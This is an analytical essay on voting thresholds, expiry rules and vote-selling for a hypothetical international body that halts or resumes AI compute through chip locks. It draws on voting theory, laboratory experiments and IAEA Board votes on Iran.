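A body that wants dangerous computing to be easier to stop than to restart might set two thresholds, such as eight of fifteen votes to halt the chips and ten to resume. When all fifteen members vote, however, some pairs of thresholds amount to a single rule. If halting takes seven votes and resuming takes nine, for example, seven members who want a halt leave only eight votes for resuming. The same is true of any two thresholds that add up to sixteen, and under such rules the result doesn't depend on whether the chips were running before the vote.

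In a fifteen-member body, if the thresholds for halting and resuming add up to more than sixteen, some vote counts change nothing. For example, if halting takes eight votes and resuming takes ten, the chips stay as they are, running or halted, when eight or nine members favor computing. If the thresholds add up to less than sixteen, the same split can pass both motions. If halting takes six votes and resuming takes eight, a steady split of seven for a halt and eight against would stop the chips at one vote and restart them at the next. To prevent this, if four members can stop the chips, restarting them has to take at least twelve votes.

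A default-lapse design with a single renewal threshold, such as Buterin's, has no gap between the signatures needed to keep chips running and those needed to restart them. If k of n members must sign, n − k + 1 can halt compute by withholding their signatures, and k can resume it. Engineers could create a gap by making the security processor require extra signatures once an authorization has run out. But an authorization would also run out while a chip spent a month in a repair shop, and the processor could not distinguish this from a worldwide halt. The repaired chip would stay off in any week when only eight or nine members signed, even though that would be enough to keep other chips running.

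### How long a halt would last

In a simple model, fifteen members vote once a month on whether to resume, starting a month after the halt begins. Each member is equally likely to vote for or against, independently of the others and of its own earlier votes. Of the 2¹⁵ (32,768) equally likely ways they can vote, 16,384 have at least eight members in favor, 4,944 have at least ten, and 576 have at least twelve. If each monthly vote has probability p of succeeding, it takes 1/p monthly votes on average to resume. The halt therefore lasts an average of 2 months when resuming needs eight members in favor, 6.6 months when it needs ten, 57 months when it needs twelve, and about 2,700 years when it needs all fifteen.

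The independence assumption is very unrealistic, and dropping it can change the answer in either direction. The table gives the average length of a halt, in months, under that assumption and three others.

| Votes needed to resume | Independent members | Three blocs of five vote together | All members reconsider only every six months | Four members always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
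| 10 | 6.6 | 2 | 35 | 171 |
| 12 | 57 | 8 | 336 | Never ends |

When members change their votes in blocs of five, halts are shorter because getting ten votes is no harder than getting eight. Halts are longer when some members have fixed opinions. Governments have both allies and fixed opinions, so the figure of 57 months is not a forecast. In every column, though, requiring twelve votes to resume produces a much longer halt than requiring eight, and a few members committed to the halt can make it permanent if the threshold is high.

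### The case for a higher bar to resume

Different thresholds for stopping and resuming need a reason that depends on whether the chips are currently running. People who favor a higher threshold for resuming usually start from irreversibility, since a mistaken resumption may do permanent damage while a needless halt can end next month. The formula for a single vote already includes this difference, and it gives the same result whether the chips are running or stopped.

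One such reason is that data centers cannot plan, and hospitals cannot rely on them, if the authorizing body keeps reversing its decisions. When eight votes are enough for either change, the coin-flipping members switch the chips on or off six times a year on average. Raising only the threshold for resuming to ten reduces this to 2.8 times a year but keeps the chips halted 77% of the time. Raising both thresholds to ten reduces it to 1.8, with the chips halted half the time. Founders who only want to avoid constant switching should therefore raise both thresholds.

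Repeated voting is another reason to require more votes for resuming. Suppose a danger lasts all year, each member judges it correctly 70% of the time, and every monthly vote rests on fresh, independent evidence. If resuming takes eight votes, the body has a 46% chance of resuming by mistake during the year. If it takes ten, the chance is 4.3%. The higher threshold adds little delay, since a halt that was unnecessary from the start lasts 1.4 months on average instead of 1.05. However, repeated votes on whether to halt multiply false halts in the same way, so this is also an argument for raising both thresholds. A body that kept a running total of its evidence, instead of starting again each month, would have less need to raise either threshold.

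#### Waiting and learning

The remaining reason is that members may learn something during a halt. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) analyzes a group that can start an irreversible project now or wait, learn more, and vote again. Each voter has an even chance of gaining from the project in each of two periods. At the first vote, voters know only whether they gain in the first period. The project costs every voter c per period and pays 1 to those who gain. Founders choose the threshold before they know c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

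If the first vote were final, simple majority would be the best rule. When the group can wait, the best threshold lies between about 7/11 of the votes (63.6%) and two thirds, apart from rounding. For fifteen voters, the proof leaves ten votes as the only possible best threshold. Simple majority becomes the worst of the rules considered, worse even than unanimity.

Under simple majority, a rejected project has an even chance of passing next time, which distorts the first vote. A voter who would lose from a good project today blocks it, hoping to gain by starting it later. A voter who would gain from a bad project today accepts it, because the others may impose it later anyway. A higher threshold makes a bad project less likely to pass at the second vote, so waiting is safer. It also makes a good project less likely to pass later, so voters are more willing to accept it now.

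If the consequences of resuming cannot be undone, resuming corresponds to the project in the model and the halt corresponds to waiting. The best rule under the model is then to require ten votes of fifteen to resume. The model does not support pairing this rule with a low threshold for halting. When Messner and Polborn let voters cancel a project that is already running, they find that the best rule requires a supermajority for cancelling too. The best threshold for both decisions rises slightly, to between 7/11 and 3/4.

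They also allow the threshold to change between the two votes. The best arrangement then requires little more than a simple majority at the first vote and at least 7/11 at the second. They doubt that most institutions could use it, because people would argue over whether a proposal was new or just an old one reworded. That problem would hardly arise here, since a halt has a starting date. But members would have one fairly easy chance to resume, and if that vote failed, the halt could last a very long time.

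Several assumptions limit how far founders can apply this result. It assumes that voters disagree about who gains rather than how dangerous the project is, that they cannot pay one another and, most importantly, that whether a voter gains today has no bearing on whether it gains tomorrow. As voters' interests become more stable, the best threshold falls toward a simple majority, but it reaches one only if interests never change. Governments with large AI industries know roughly where their interests will lie next year, so the best threshold for them is probably below ten. If governments' interests tend to move together, however, the case for a supermajority is stronger.

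### The case against

A halt can also cause irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients whose treatment would have arrived six months earlier if AI research had continued. Someone who thinks a missed halt could end civilization will still consider it much worse than those deaths, but it is too simple to say that halts are reversible and resumptions are not. The longer a halt lasts, the greater the advantage to anyone with chips outside the lock.

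A high threshold for resuming also gives a minority more power. If resuming takes ten votes, six members can keep the chips halted even when the other nine want them running. The six may have no better evidence than the nine, and some may only want to hold back a competitor.

A high threshold for resuming, even if founders set it out of caution, can make members less willing to halt. Suppose an alarm makes a one-month halt worth 2 units to a government with many data centers. The government expects the alarm to pass after that month, and expects to lose 1 unit for every further month of halt. If resuming takes eight votes and the others vote roughly as in the coin-flipping model, it expects a two-month halt, for a net gain of 1 unit, and votes to halt. If resuming takes ten votes, it expects 5.6 further months after the first, for a net loss of 3.6 units, and votes against the halt.

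#### When today's result becomes tomorrow's default

*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper 2010, final version 2016) studies this effect in general. A group chooses repeatedly between two policies, and the current one stays until a large enough majority votes to replace it. Each voter has a fixed leaning, and a shock in each period pushes everyone's preferences in the same direction. For chips, the shock might be an alarming test result.

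Voters in this model know that the default matters only when they disagree, so each considers which default it would want in a future disagreement. A voter that leans toward computing will then oppose a halt that it would accept for this month alone, and one that leans toward caution will oppose a resumption that it thinks is safe this month. Both vote as if their views were more extreme than they are. They therefore disagree more often, which makes the default more valuable and pushes their votes further apart.

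The effect can be very large. In one example with two voters, the voters' true preferences agree 64% of the time, yet as they become very patient, the policy stops responding to events at all. Raising the required majority strengthens the effect, because the deciding voters have more extreme leanings and each also exaggerates more. Under simple majority with an odd number of voters, the effect disappears because the middle voter always decides and has no need to secure a favorable default.

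Voters exaggerate most when they expect a shock to be brief. A member that expects an alarm to last for years has less reason to worry that the halt will outlast it. A body with high thresholds for both stopping and resuming would therefore be most likely to deadlock over false or short-lived alarms, and it might deadlock with compute either running or halted.

The model assumes that members know their own preferences, so it leaves out the case where their votes reveal evidence about danger. Its central mechanism requires only that members look ahead and that a halt is hard to end once it begins. Both conditions seem likely in an authorizing body.

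#### When members learn only by running the chips

In Messner and Polborn's model, voters learn while they wait. In Strulovici's *Learning While Voting* (2009, final version 2010), by contrast, voters choose between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that is good for some and bad for others, and they learn who gains only while the risky option runs. Once they stop it, nobody's opinion can change, so they never restart it and the threshold for resuming is irrelevant.

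Each voter fears that it will turn out to lose from the risky option while the winners have enough votes to continue, or that it will turn out to gain while the others have enough votes to stop. Both fears make the risky option less attractive to try, so under simple majority the group stops earlier than would be best for its members as a whole. No fixed threshold solves this, because requiring more votes to continue reduces the first fear but increases the second.

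A threshold that changes on a schedule does fix it in his main model. The number of votes needed to keep the risky option running should start low and rise, because an option worth continuing should produce more known winners over time. Suppose the safe option gives each of fifteen voters 1 unit, while the risky one gives winners 4 and losers nothing. Four winners make the risky option worthwhile, since their total of 16 is more than 15, so the requirement would rise to four votes and stay there. Voters must fix the schedule at the start, because if they can change it later, those in control at each stage will choose a rule that suits themselves. In a related model, *Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020) finds that the best rule allows no votes partway through a trial.

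Chip authorization more closely resembles another version of Strulovici's model, in which the only news is of catastrophes and voters grow more confident the longer they go without one. They may still stop too early, but they may also continue too long, because voters who have escaped harm ignore those who haven't. The argument for a rising schedule no longer applies directly. The catastrophes in this version also strike voters separately and leave them able to vote again, unlike the disaster that supporters of a halt fear most. Strulovici leaves irreversible decisions for later work.

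Whether the threshold for resuming should be high therefore depends a good deal on what people could learn during a halt. If safety researchers could keep testing existing models under a baseline ruleset, waiting would produce evidence, which is some reason to require a supermajority to end the halt. If the halt also stopped those tests, members might meet every month with no new evidence, and a high threshold would only prolong a decision based on what they believed on the first day.

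### What expires, and who has to find the votes

A body can keep today's result from becoming tomorrow's default by giving decisions an expiry date. Dziuda and Loeper find that, under fairly general conditions, voters are better off on average when each period starts from a fixed default than when the last decision stays in force. Their result holds for a suitably chosen default, so it isn't a reason for founders to favor expiry regardless of the state the chips return to. Expiry could be applied to chip authorization in at least four ways.

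| Design | Who must assemble votes | Who gains from deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| The authorization expires | Members who want the chips to run, at every renewal | Members who want a halt, and any who would sell their vote |
| The halt expires | Members who want a halt, to start it and again each time it runs out | Members who want the chips to run |
| Both expire | Whichever side dislikes the state that comes next | Each side in turn |
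| The votes needed to prolong a halt rise with time | Members who want a halt, in growing numbers | Members who want the chips to run, increasingly so |

When the authorization to run the chips expires each week, supporters of computing must win a vote to renew it, and the chips stop if they fail. This suits founders who mainly fear failing to halt when they should, provided that routine renewals pass. Because the default is the same every week, a member can also let the authorization lapse during an alarm without making the chips harder to restart, as long as resuming takes no more votes than renewing.

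If a halt expires automatically, the members who want to continue it must win a vote, rather than those who want to end it. A government that fears an endless halt can agree to one that ends after sixty days unless the members vote to renew it, as with the director-general's thirty-day measures in the treaty drafts. The weakness is that the halt can end because nobody managed to organize a vote, even though the danger remains.

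A halt that ends unless members vote to prolong it is also awkward to build. A chip starts only when it receives a signed authorization, so someone must sign one before chips can restart. If members signed in advance, with a later starting date, and gave the authorization to the chips' owners, the owners could defeat a later vote to prolong the halt by keeping the cancellation from reaching their chips. The members would have to leave the authorization with a custodian, who would release it unless they voted to prolong the halt, and who could therefore end the halt alone.

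If authorizations and halts both expire, a deadlock would make the chips alternate between running and stopping. With authorizations lasting three months and halts lasting one, the chips would run three quarters of the time. Neither side could win permanently by refusing to vote, which gives both some reason to negotiate, but the switching would be expensive. Founders could reduce the cost by having authorizations and halts both expire into a third state, such as a baseline ruleset.

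#### A rising threshold for prolonging a halt

The fourth design is meant to allow long halts only when nearly everyone agrees. A charter might require eight of fifteen votes to prolong a halt at each of the first three monthly votes, nine at the next two, eleven at the next two, and twelve after that. A minority that wants to end the halt gains power as the threshold rises, so supporters have a reason to produce evidence early and keep the halt as mild as they can.

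The number of votes needed to continue the halt rises over time even if the danger remains. If the danger persists and each member recognizes it 70% of the time at each vote, a halt that always needs eight votes to continue has a 70% chance of lasting through seven monthly votes. Under the rising schedule, the chance is 17%. The design suits brief emergencies, and founders who expect the science of AI safety to take years should avoid it.

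The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a similar device to limit governments' emergency powers. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argued that Ackerman's own diagnosis of the problem rules out his solution. An authorizing body could face a similar problem. If the schedule exists because frightened members cannot be trusted to end a halt, the same members may vote to suspend the schedule, unless the charter makes suspending it harder than prolonging the halt.

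Members probably would not always add an expiry date voluntarily when one was useful. Dziuda and Loeper sketch a case in which voters can choose whether each decision expires. Supporters of a change offer an expiry clause only if they need it to win over a reluctant voter. Otherwise they leave it out so that the change remains the default. Founders who want halts to expire should therefore write expiry into the charter.

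### Selling a vote

Regular renewals also let members trade their votes, perhaps for a trade concession or support in a border dispute. How much a member can demand depends on how many others could supply the missing vote. Suppose renewal takes ten votes, nine members want it, and a lapse would do those nine 100 units of harm in total. If the other six members don't care either way, they compete to supply the tenth vote, and the amount each can demand falls toward zero. If five of the six are firm opponents, the remaining member can demand concessions worth nearly 100 units.

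Requiring more votes to resume than to renew makes this worse. If renewing takes eight votes but restarting after a lapse takes ten, the buyers need two more votes once the chips have stopped, and their losses grow every month. A member that plans to sell its vote therefore has a reason to let the authorization lapse first.

Payments are not always harmful. Messner and Polborn note that if everyone's gains and losses were visible and payments were easy, any voting rule would produce the outcome with the largest total benefit, because those who gain could compensate those who lose. Strulovici is more doubtful, because when several members would benefit from winning over a reluctant voter, each would like the others to pay, and the deal may fail even though all of them would have benefited.

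The greater worry for chip authorization is that a sold vote carries no information about danger, since a government with an alarming test result could still sign in exchange for payment. Digital signatures make such deals easier to enforce because a buyer who can see which members signed can confirm that the seller did. Longer authorizations give members fewer chances to sell their votes, from fifty-two a year with weekly renewal to four with quarterly renewal, but they also delay a halt.

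If a halt expires unless members vote to continue it, the incentive to buy votes shifts to the halt's opponents, including governments with large AI industries and a lot to spend. Their task gets easier as the number of votes needed to continue the halt rises over time. Once a halt needs twelve votes to continue and has exactly twelve supporters, buying one supporter's vote is enough to end it.

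## Laboratory and survey experiments on voting rules

Economists have tested several of these voting rules on volunteers, who vote in small groups for small sums of money. These experiments can show whether people vote the way a theory assumes, and some of the theories assume a good deal of strategic reasoning. The experiments can't predict how a government would vote on AI, because the volunteers don't answer to a parliament or an army.

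### Guessing the color of a jar

Most experiments on pooling judgments use the same task. A computer picks a red jar or a blue jar at random and doesn't reveal which. The red jar contains a larger share of red balls than the blue jar. Each member of a group privately sees one ball from the chosen jar, and then the group votes on the jar's color. Everyone earns more if the group is right, so members share a goal and differ only in what they have seen. For chip authorization, the blue jar can stand for a week when it is safe to keep computing, and the red jar for a week when it is dangerous.

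Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's claim that requiring unanimity can lead juries to convict more innocent people. Under unanimity, many participants did vote against their own evidence, the colour of a ball they had seen, as strategic jurors should. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. The best explanation was that people sometimes choose the worse option, especially when the difference in payoff is small. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction.

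A larger experiment by Bouton and colleagues added their veto rule, under which a member can vote no without blocking the decision. In 2012, 864 students at the University of Bonn took part in one of eight versions. In each of 50 rounds, the eighteen students in a session split into two new groups of nine, and each group chose between red, the default, and blue. Under unanimity, a group chose blue only if all nine voted for it. Under the veto rule, it chose blue only if blue had a majority and nobody cast a veto. Each student earned 100 points if the group was right and 10 if it was wrong, and learned the correct answer after every round.

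In one setting, 70% of the balls in each jar matched the jar's color, so each student's evidence was right 70% of the time, the same accuracy as the members in the fifteen-member example. In another setting, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue and 30% of those in the red jar were red. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the last 25 rounds.

| Rule | Evidence equally reliable both ways | Red balls rare but very informative |
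|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity to choose blue | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |

When the evidence was equally reliable both ways, groups under unanimity were wrong three times as often as the other groups. Almost all of the extra mistakes were failures to choose blue, which are false halts if blue means renewing the chips' authorization. Bouton and colleagues used the students' votes to simulate groups in which five members saw blue balls and four saw red. Under unanimity, only 4% of those groups correctly chose blue.

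The students voted somewhat strategically, but less so than the theory predicts. In theory, a student with a red ball should vote blue anyway 77% of the time, because a red vote matters only when the other eight all vote blue. The students did so 53% of the time, with about 41% of them always doing it and 31% never. Unanimity would have performed badly in any case, with a mistake rate of 34% under fully strategic voting and 48% under fully honest voting. Real members in the fifteen-member example would probably vote somewhere between these extremes, and unanimous renewal caused far too many false halts at both.

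In the other setting, a red ball was 30 times as likely to come from the red jar as from the blue one, while a blue ball was only 1.4 times as likely to come from the blue jar. One red ball was thus stronger evidence than eight blue ones, and simple majority became the worst rule. The difference between unanimity and the veto rule was not statistically significant. This setting resembles a body whose members rarely raise false alarms but often miss real dangers, so the result supports the theoretical case for letting a minority halt AI compute.

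The students knew how many balls of each color were in the jars, but a founder would not know whether a government's alarm is strong or weak evidence. That uncertainty is a reason to prefer the veto rule, which did well in both settings, whereas majority and unanimity each did badly in one. Students also held back from vetoing when they should have. With equally reliable evidence, vetoes made up less than 2% of votes, and 91% of students never cast one in the last 25 rounds.

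However, the students had no selfish reason to veto because all nine received the same payment, whereas a government that expected to lose from a decision would have one. The students could also learn from 25 earlier rounds in which the computer showed them the right answer, but an authorizing body might vote for years without finding out whether a halt had been necessary.

The names of the options could also matter. Bouton and colleagues' constructive abstention is logically identical to the veto rule, but mild objectors abstain and a red vote blocks the decision. Someone who simply votes for the color of their ball would therefore block decisions on weak evidence. Under the original labels, the same person would fail to block when the evidence was strong. If founders want members to use their veto rarely, they should call it a veto and let members vote an ordinary no.

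### Talking before the vote

Bouton and colleagues didn't let members communicate, but real delegates would certainly talk to each other. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity with and without discussion. In some groups everyone wanted the same thing, and in others members' interests conflicted. Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different results, as theory predicts. Discussion made those differences much smaller and improved decisions under every rule. According to Bouton and colleagues, discussion reduced the effect of the voting rule even where theory predicts it should not.

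If governments behaved similarly, founders could worry less about whether to require eight votes or ten, and more about whether members talk frankly before they vote. But participants in these experiments reveal only the color of a ball, whereas a government that shares an alarming test result may expose a company's secrets or its own spying. Its rivals might also suspect it of exaggerating, and would have no easy way to check. Discussion also doesn't help when a member is absent or has lost its key.

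The order of voting also affects behavior. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared simultaneous with sequential voting in juries, under both unanimity and majority rule, and people voted significantly differently in the two formats. Digital signatures arrive one at a time. If the body published each one immediately, later signers would know how many had signed and whether their signature could still change the result. Members could avoid this by submitting sealed votes, opening them together and only then signing.

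### Votes that bind everyone

A halt requires members to agree on what is dangerous and to give up something they want. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next five people. Otherwise, it stays empty and every later group gets nothing. The people who show restraint gain nothing from it.

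When each person chose freely, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools soon ran out. The experimenters started 20 pools. Eighteen of the games continued to a second group, but only four of those pools had refilled, and none was left by the fourth group. In most groups, a minority of people depleted the pool by taking too much.

In another version, all five people proposed an amount, and the median (middle) proposal applied to everyone. Three people who wanted restraint could then overrule two who did not. All twenty pools survived to the end of the game.

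The vote helped partly because restraint needed the support of only a majority, not the whole group. If 68% of people are willing to show restraint, only 15% of random groups of five consist entirely of such people, but 81% have a majority of them. People also proposed taking less than they would have taken on their own, and the share showing restraint rose to 88%, enough to form a majority in 98.6% of groups. Hauser and colleagues think many people are willing to hold back if they know that others must do the same.

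Voting became somewhat less effective when players had to give up more to preserve the pool. Each time the experimenters lowered the safe total by ten units, the chance that a pool survived fell by about 15 percentage points. A global halt could require some governments to give up far more than a few units from a pool, so the perfect record in the basic version is a poor guide to how a halt would fare.

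#### When the vote binds only some

Hauser and colleagues also tested a vote that bound only three of the five. Each of the three took the median of their proposals, while the other two chose their own amounts without learning the result. If the three took 10 units each, the other two had to stay within 20 between them, so if one took the maximum, nothing was left for the other.

In simulations based on people's actual choices, 84% of pools survived fifteen generations when the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5% survived when it bound three people. Hauser and colleagues compare this partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that set binding targets for only some countries.

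For chip authorization, the two free players resemble governments with chips outside the lock. The comparison is imperfect, because any overuse in the game destroys the pool, whereas a small unlocked cluster might do little harm. But the experiment supports the theoretical point that a majority vote must be enforceable on the losers. It also suggests that unlocked chips would let their owners keep computing and might lead other governments that would have supported a halt to stop voting for one.

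The game is much fairer than a real halt would be. Each player has one vote and gives up the same amount by showing restraint, while a halt would cost the United States much more than a country with no data centers. Players also vote on their own behalf, whereas members of an authorizing body would vote as representatives. Balmford, Marino and Hauser, who later repeated the experiment, point to other research in which cooperation fell when elected representatives decided for their voters.

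### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in Hauser and colleagues' game knew the exact limit, whereas nobody knows how much computing it would take to build an AI system that escapes human control. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied how uncertainty about such a limit affects voluntary cooperation.

In one experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten tokens at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and each token anyone bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 tokens, every member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

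Eight of ten groups reached 150 tokens and avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one student bought far fewer tokens than promised. When the students knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it.

The result was very different when the loss was certain to be €15 but the number of tokens needed to prevent it could be anything from 100 to 200. Groups then bought 77 tokens on average, which was too few even if only 100 were needed. Results were similar when the size of the loss was also unknown. Of the twenty groups that did not know how many tokens they needed, sixteen were certain to suffer the loss. The other four had at least an 80% chance of suffering it, and all four did.

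This happened even though students proposed a higher group total when the safe number was unknown, about 166 tokens instead of 150. When only the safe number was uncertain, 82% of them bought fewer tokens than they had pledged, compared with 2% when everything was known.

If the safe number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional token within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer (1% of €15), plus the €0.05 that every token pays, for a total of €0.20. The token costs €1, so buying it makes no sense for the individual, although it is worth ten times as much to the whole group, or €2. When the safe number is known and the group is one token short, buying that token saves the buyer €15.

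#### How precise the warning must be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how much uncertainty people could tolerate before cooperation broke down. Suppose a group has bought just enough tokens to be safe in the worst case. A member who holds back one expensive token saves a net €0.95, after losing the €0.05 payment, but raises the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range of possible thresholds. Cooperation can last if that range is no wider than about 15.8 tokens (15 ÷ 0.95), because holding back then doesn't pay.

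The results, from 500 students in total, came close to this prediction. The first and last rows of the table match the results of the 2012 study, so some of these students probably also took part in that study.

| Tokens needed to be safe | Groups of ten that avoided the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
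| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation failed when the safe number was uncertain by about 7% in either direction. Estimates of how much computing would make AI dangerous are far less precise. Better safety research could narrow the range greatly and still leave governments with a reason to hope that others will hold back instead. A treaty can set an exact limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, but governments know that exceeding it will not necessarily cause a catastrophe.

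These experiments had no binding vote, so they test a voluntary pause rather than an authorizing body. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) combines voting with uncertainty about the threshold. In it, 415 people recruited online played the shared-pool game, this time with a safe total of 40 units. Some players knew this figure, and others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50.

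With free choice, groups left enough for the pool to refill 17% of the time when they knew the limit and 23% when they did not. With a median vote, they did so 88% of the time when they knew the limit and 85% when they did not. Not knowing the limit made little difference under voting, but each version had only ten pools, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In simulations that reshuffled the players into new groups, uncertainty about the limit reduced the success rate under voting from 90% to 78%.

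Balmford and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the amounts people took freely had been proposals in a median vote. This separates the effect of overruling greedy players from the effect voting has on people's choices.

| Share of simulated groups that left enough for the pool to refill | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 19% | 8% |
| The same choices, counted as a median vote | 33% | 56% |
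| Choices made by people who knew they were voting | 90% | 78% |

When players knew the limit, most of the improvement came from people choosing more restraint once they knew the result would bind everyone. When they didn't know the limit, as an authorizing body wouldn't, most of it came from overruling the greedy players. A chip lock could overrule holdouts mechanically, even if governments became no more cooperative, provided the cautious members had enough votes. In this game they needed only three of five. If restraint had required unanimity, one greedy player could have blocked it, just as one government could block a halt that needed everyone's agreement.

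### Rules that experimenters have not tested

No laboratory experiment seems to have tested a group with one voting threshold for stopping something and a different one for restarting it. The case for requiring more votes to resume than to halt therefore rests on theory and on the record of real institutions.

Researchers have studied votes in which each result stays in force until a later vote replaces it, but not for decisions about danger. The economists Marco Battaglini and Thomas Palfrey reported in 2012 on committees that repeatedly divided money by majority vote under this rule. Members voted selfishly and gave little thought to later rounds, and existing divisions tended to persist. The persistence is consistent with Dziuda and Loeper's theory, in which voters oppose a halt they would otherwise accept because they expect it to be hard to end, but shortsighted voters would not oppose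 a halt for that reason. Governments have planning staffs and probably look further ahead than the participants did, so the problem could still arise in an authorizing body.

There also seems to be no experiment designed to test the unilateralist's curse. Bouton and colleagues' unanimity rule comes close, since any one of nine students could impose red on the group. With equally reliable evidence, groups made three times as many mistakes under this rule as under majority rule. Many students corrected for the curse as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, by not acting on their own evidence. More than half of the votes cast by students with red balls were for blue. But in a group of nine, a few members who always act on their own evidence are enough to cause mistakes, however cautious the others are.

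Some of these gaps would be fairly cheap to fill. Bouton and colleagues used 108 students for each version and paid them an average of €12.99 each, or about €1,400 per version. An experimenter could let the jar change color between rounds and have each group vote on whether to keep a machine running or halted. Some groups would need five of nine votes to halt or resume the machine, while others would need five to halt it and seven to resume. The results would show whether a higher threshold for resuming makes people reluctant to halt in the first place, which is the main practical objection to it.

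### Public support for a pause

Opinion polls measure support for stopping AI more directly than games do, but they give founders little help in choosing a threshold. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% favored fast, unregulated development.

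The 64% combines people who would allow development after proof of safety with people who would never allow it. These two groups would want very different rules for resuming. Someone could also support a ban on superhuman AI but oppose a switch that stops most existing AI services, or object to eight foreign governments being able to shut down American data centers.

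## The record of majority, supermajority, weighted and consensus votes

Governments that lose a vote on nuclear fuel, whaling or weapons may lose far more than the few euros at stake for volunteers in an experiment, and they can often ignore the result. International organizations have made such decisions by majority, supermajority, weighted and consensus votes, so we can compare how long the decisions took and what the losers did next. But governments also choose voting rules to suit the politics of each subject, so it is hard to tell whether the rule itself caused any result.

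### Simple majority: the nuclear agency and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Under the IAEA Statute, each member of its 35-member Board of Governors has one vote. Two thirds of the members, or 24, form a quorum, and most decisions need a majority of those "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. The fifteen-member council in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty would use nearly the same rules.

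The IAEA Board of Governors can find that a country has broken its inspection agreement and report the country to the UN Security Council. It has taken both steps against Iran twice.

| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstaining | Yes votes as a share of votes cast | Yes votes as a share of all 35 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finding of noncompliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | 96% | 63% |
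| February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| June 2024 | Censure | 20 | 2 | 12 | 91% | 57% |
| November 2024 | Censure | 19 | 3 | 12 | 86% | 54% |
| June 2025 | Finding of noncompliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 86% | 54% |
| November 2025 | Demand for information | 19 | 3 | 12 | 86% | 54% |
| June 2026 | Demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | 88% | 60% |
| September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 88% | 66% |

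No more than three governments ever voted against an IAEA Board resolution on Iran, but as many as twelve abstained. The Iran Primer, an online reference on Iranian politics, records twelve abstentions in both 2024 votes (*IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, 2024; *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, 2024). JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* gives the same number for November 2025. By June 2026 the number had fallen to ten, according to Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026).

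The treatment of abstentions mattered more than the threshold. Every resolution won at least 86% of the votes cast, so all of them would have passed even under a three-quarters rule. But if each had needed two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, only the 2006 report would have passed, and the one in September 2026 would have failed by one vote.

In a default-lapse body, where chips halt unless enough members vote to keep them running, an abstention has the same effect as a refusal. A government that abstained to avoid offending either side would therefore be helping to halt the chips. Diplomats used to the IAEA's rules would have to give up abstaining as a way to stay neutral.

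The Board can act quickly once its members have decided how to vote. Governors normally get at least 72 hours' notice of a specially called meeting under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*. In November 2025, four governments submitted a draft resolution on a Tuesday, and the Board passed it that Thursday. Larger decisions took much longer. After an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, the Board took three years to find Iran in noncompliance and another nineteen weeks to report the country to the UN Security Council. The Board made its second finding on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, and reported Iran again almost fifteen months later.

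The nineteen weeks between the Board's votes were useful because Russia and China, which could both have vetoed any action by the Security Council, abstained in September 2005 but voted yes in February 2006. That July the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and sanctions followed. The Board used the same voting rule in September 2026, but Russia and China voted no, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely.

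Iran did not comply either time. In 2006 it stopped applying the stricter inspection rules it had accepted voluntarily and kept enriching uranium. In June 2025 it responded to the Board's finding by announcing another enrichment site. Israel attacked the next day, the United States later joined in, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that inspectors still had no access to key sites when the Board voted in September 2026. Iran's president then said his country would accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

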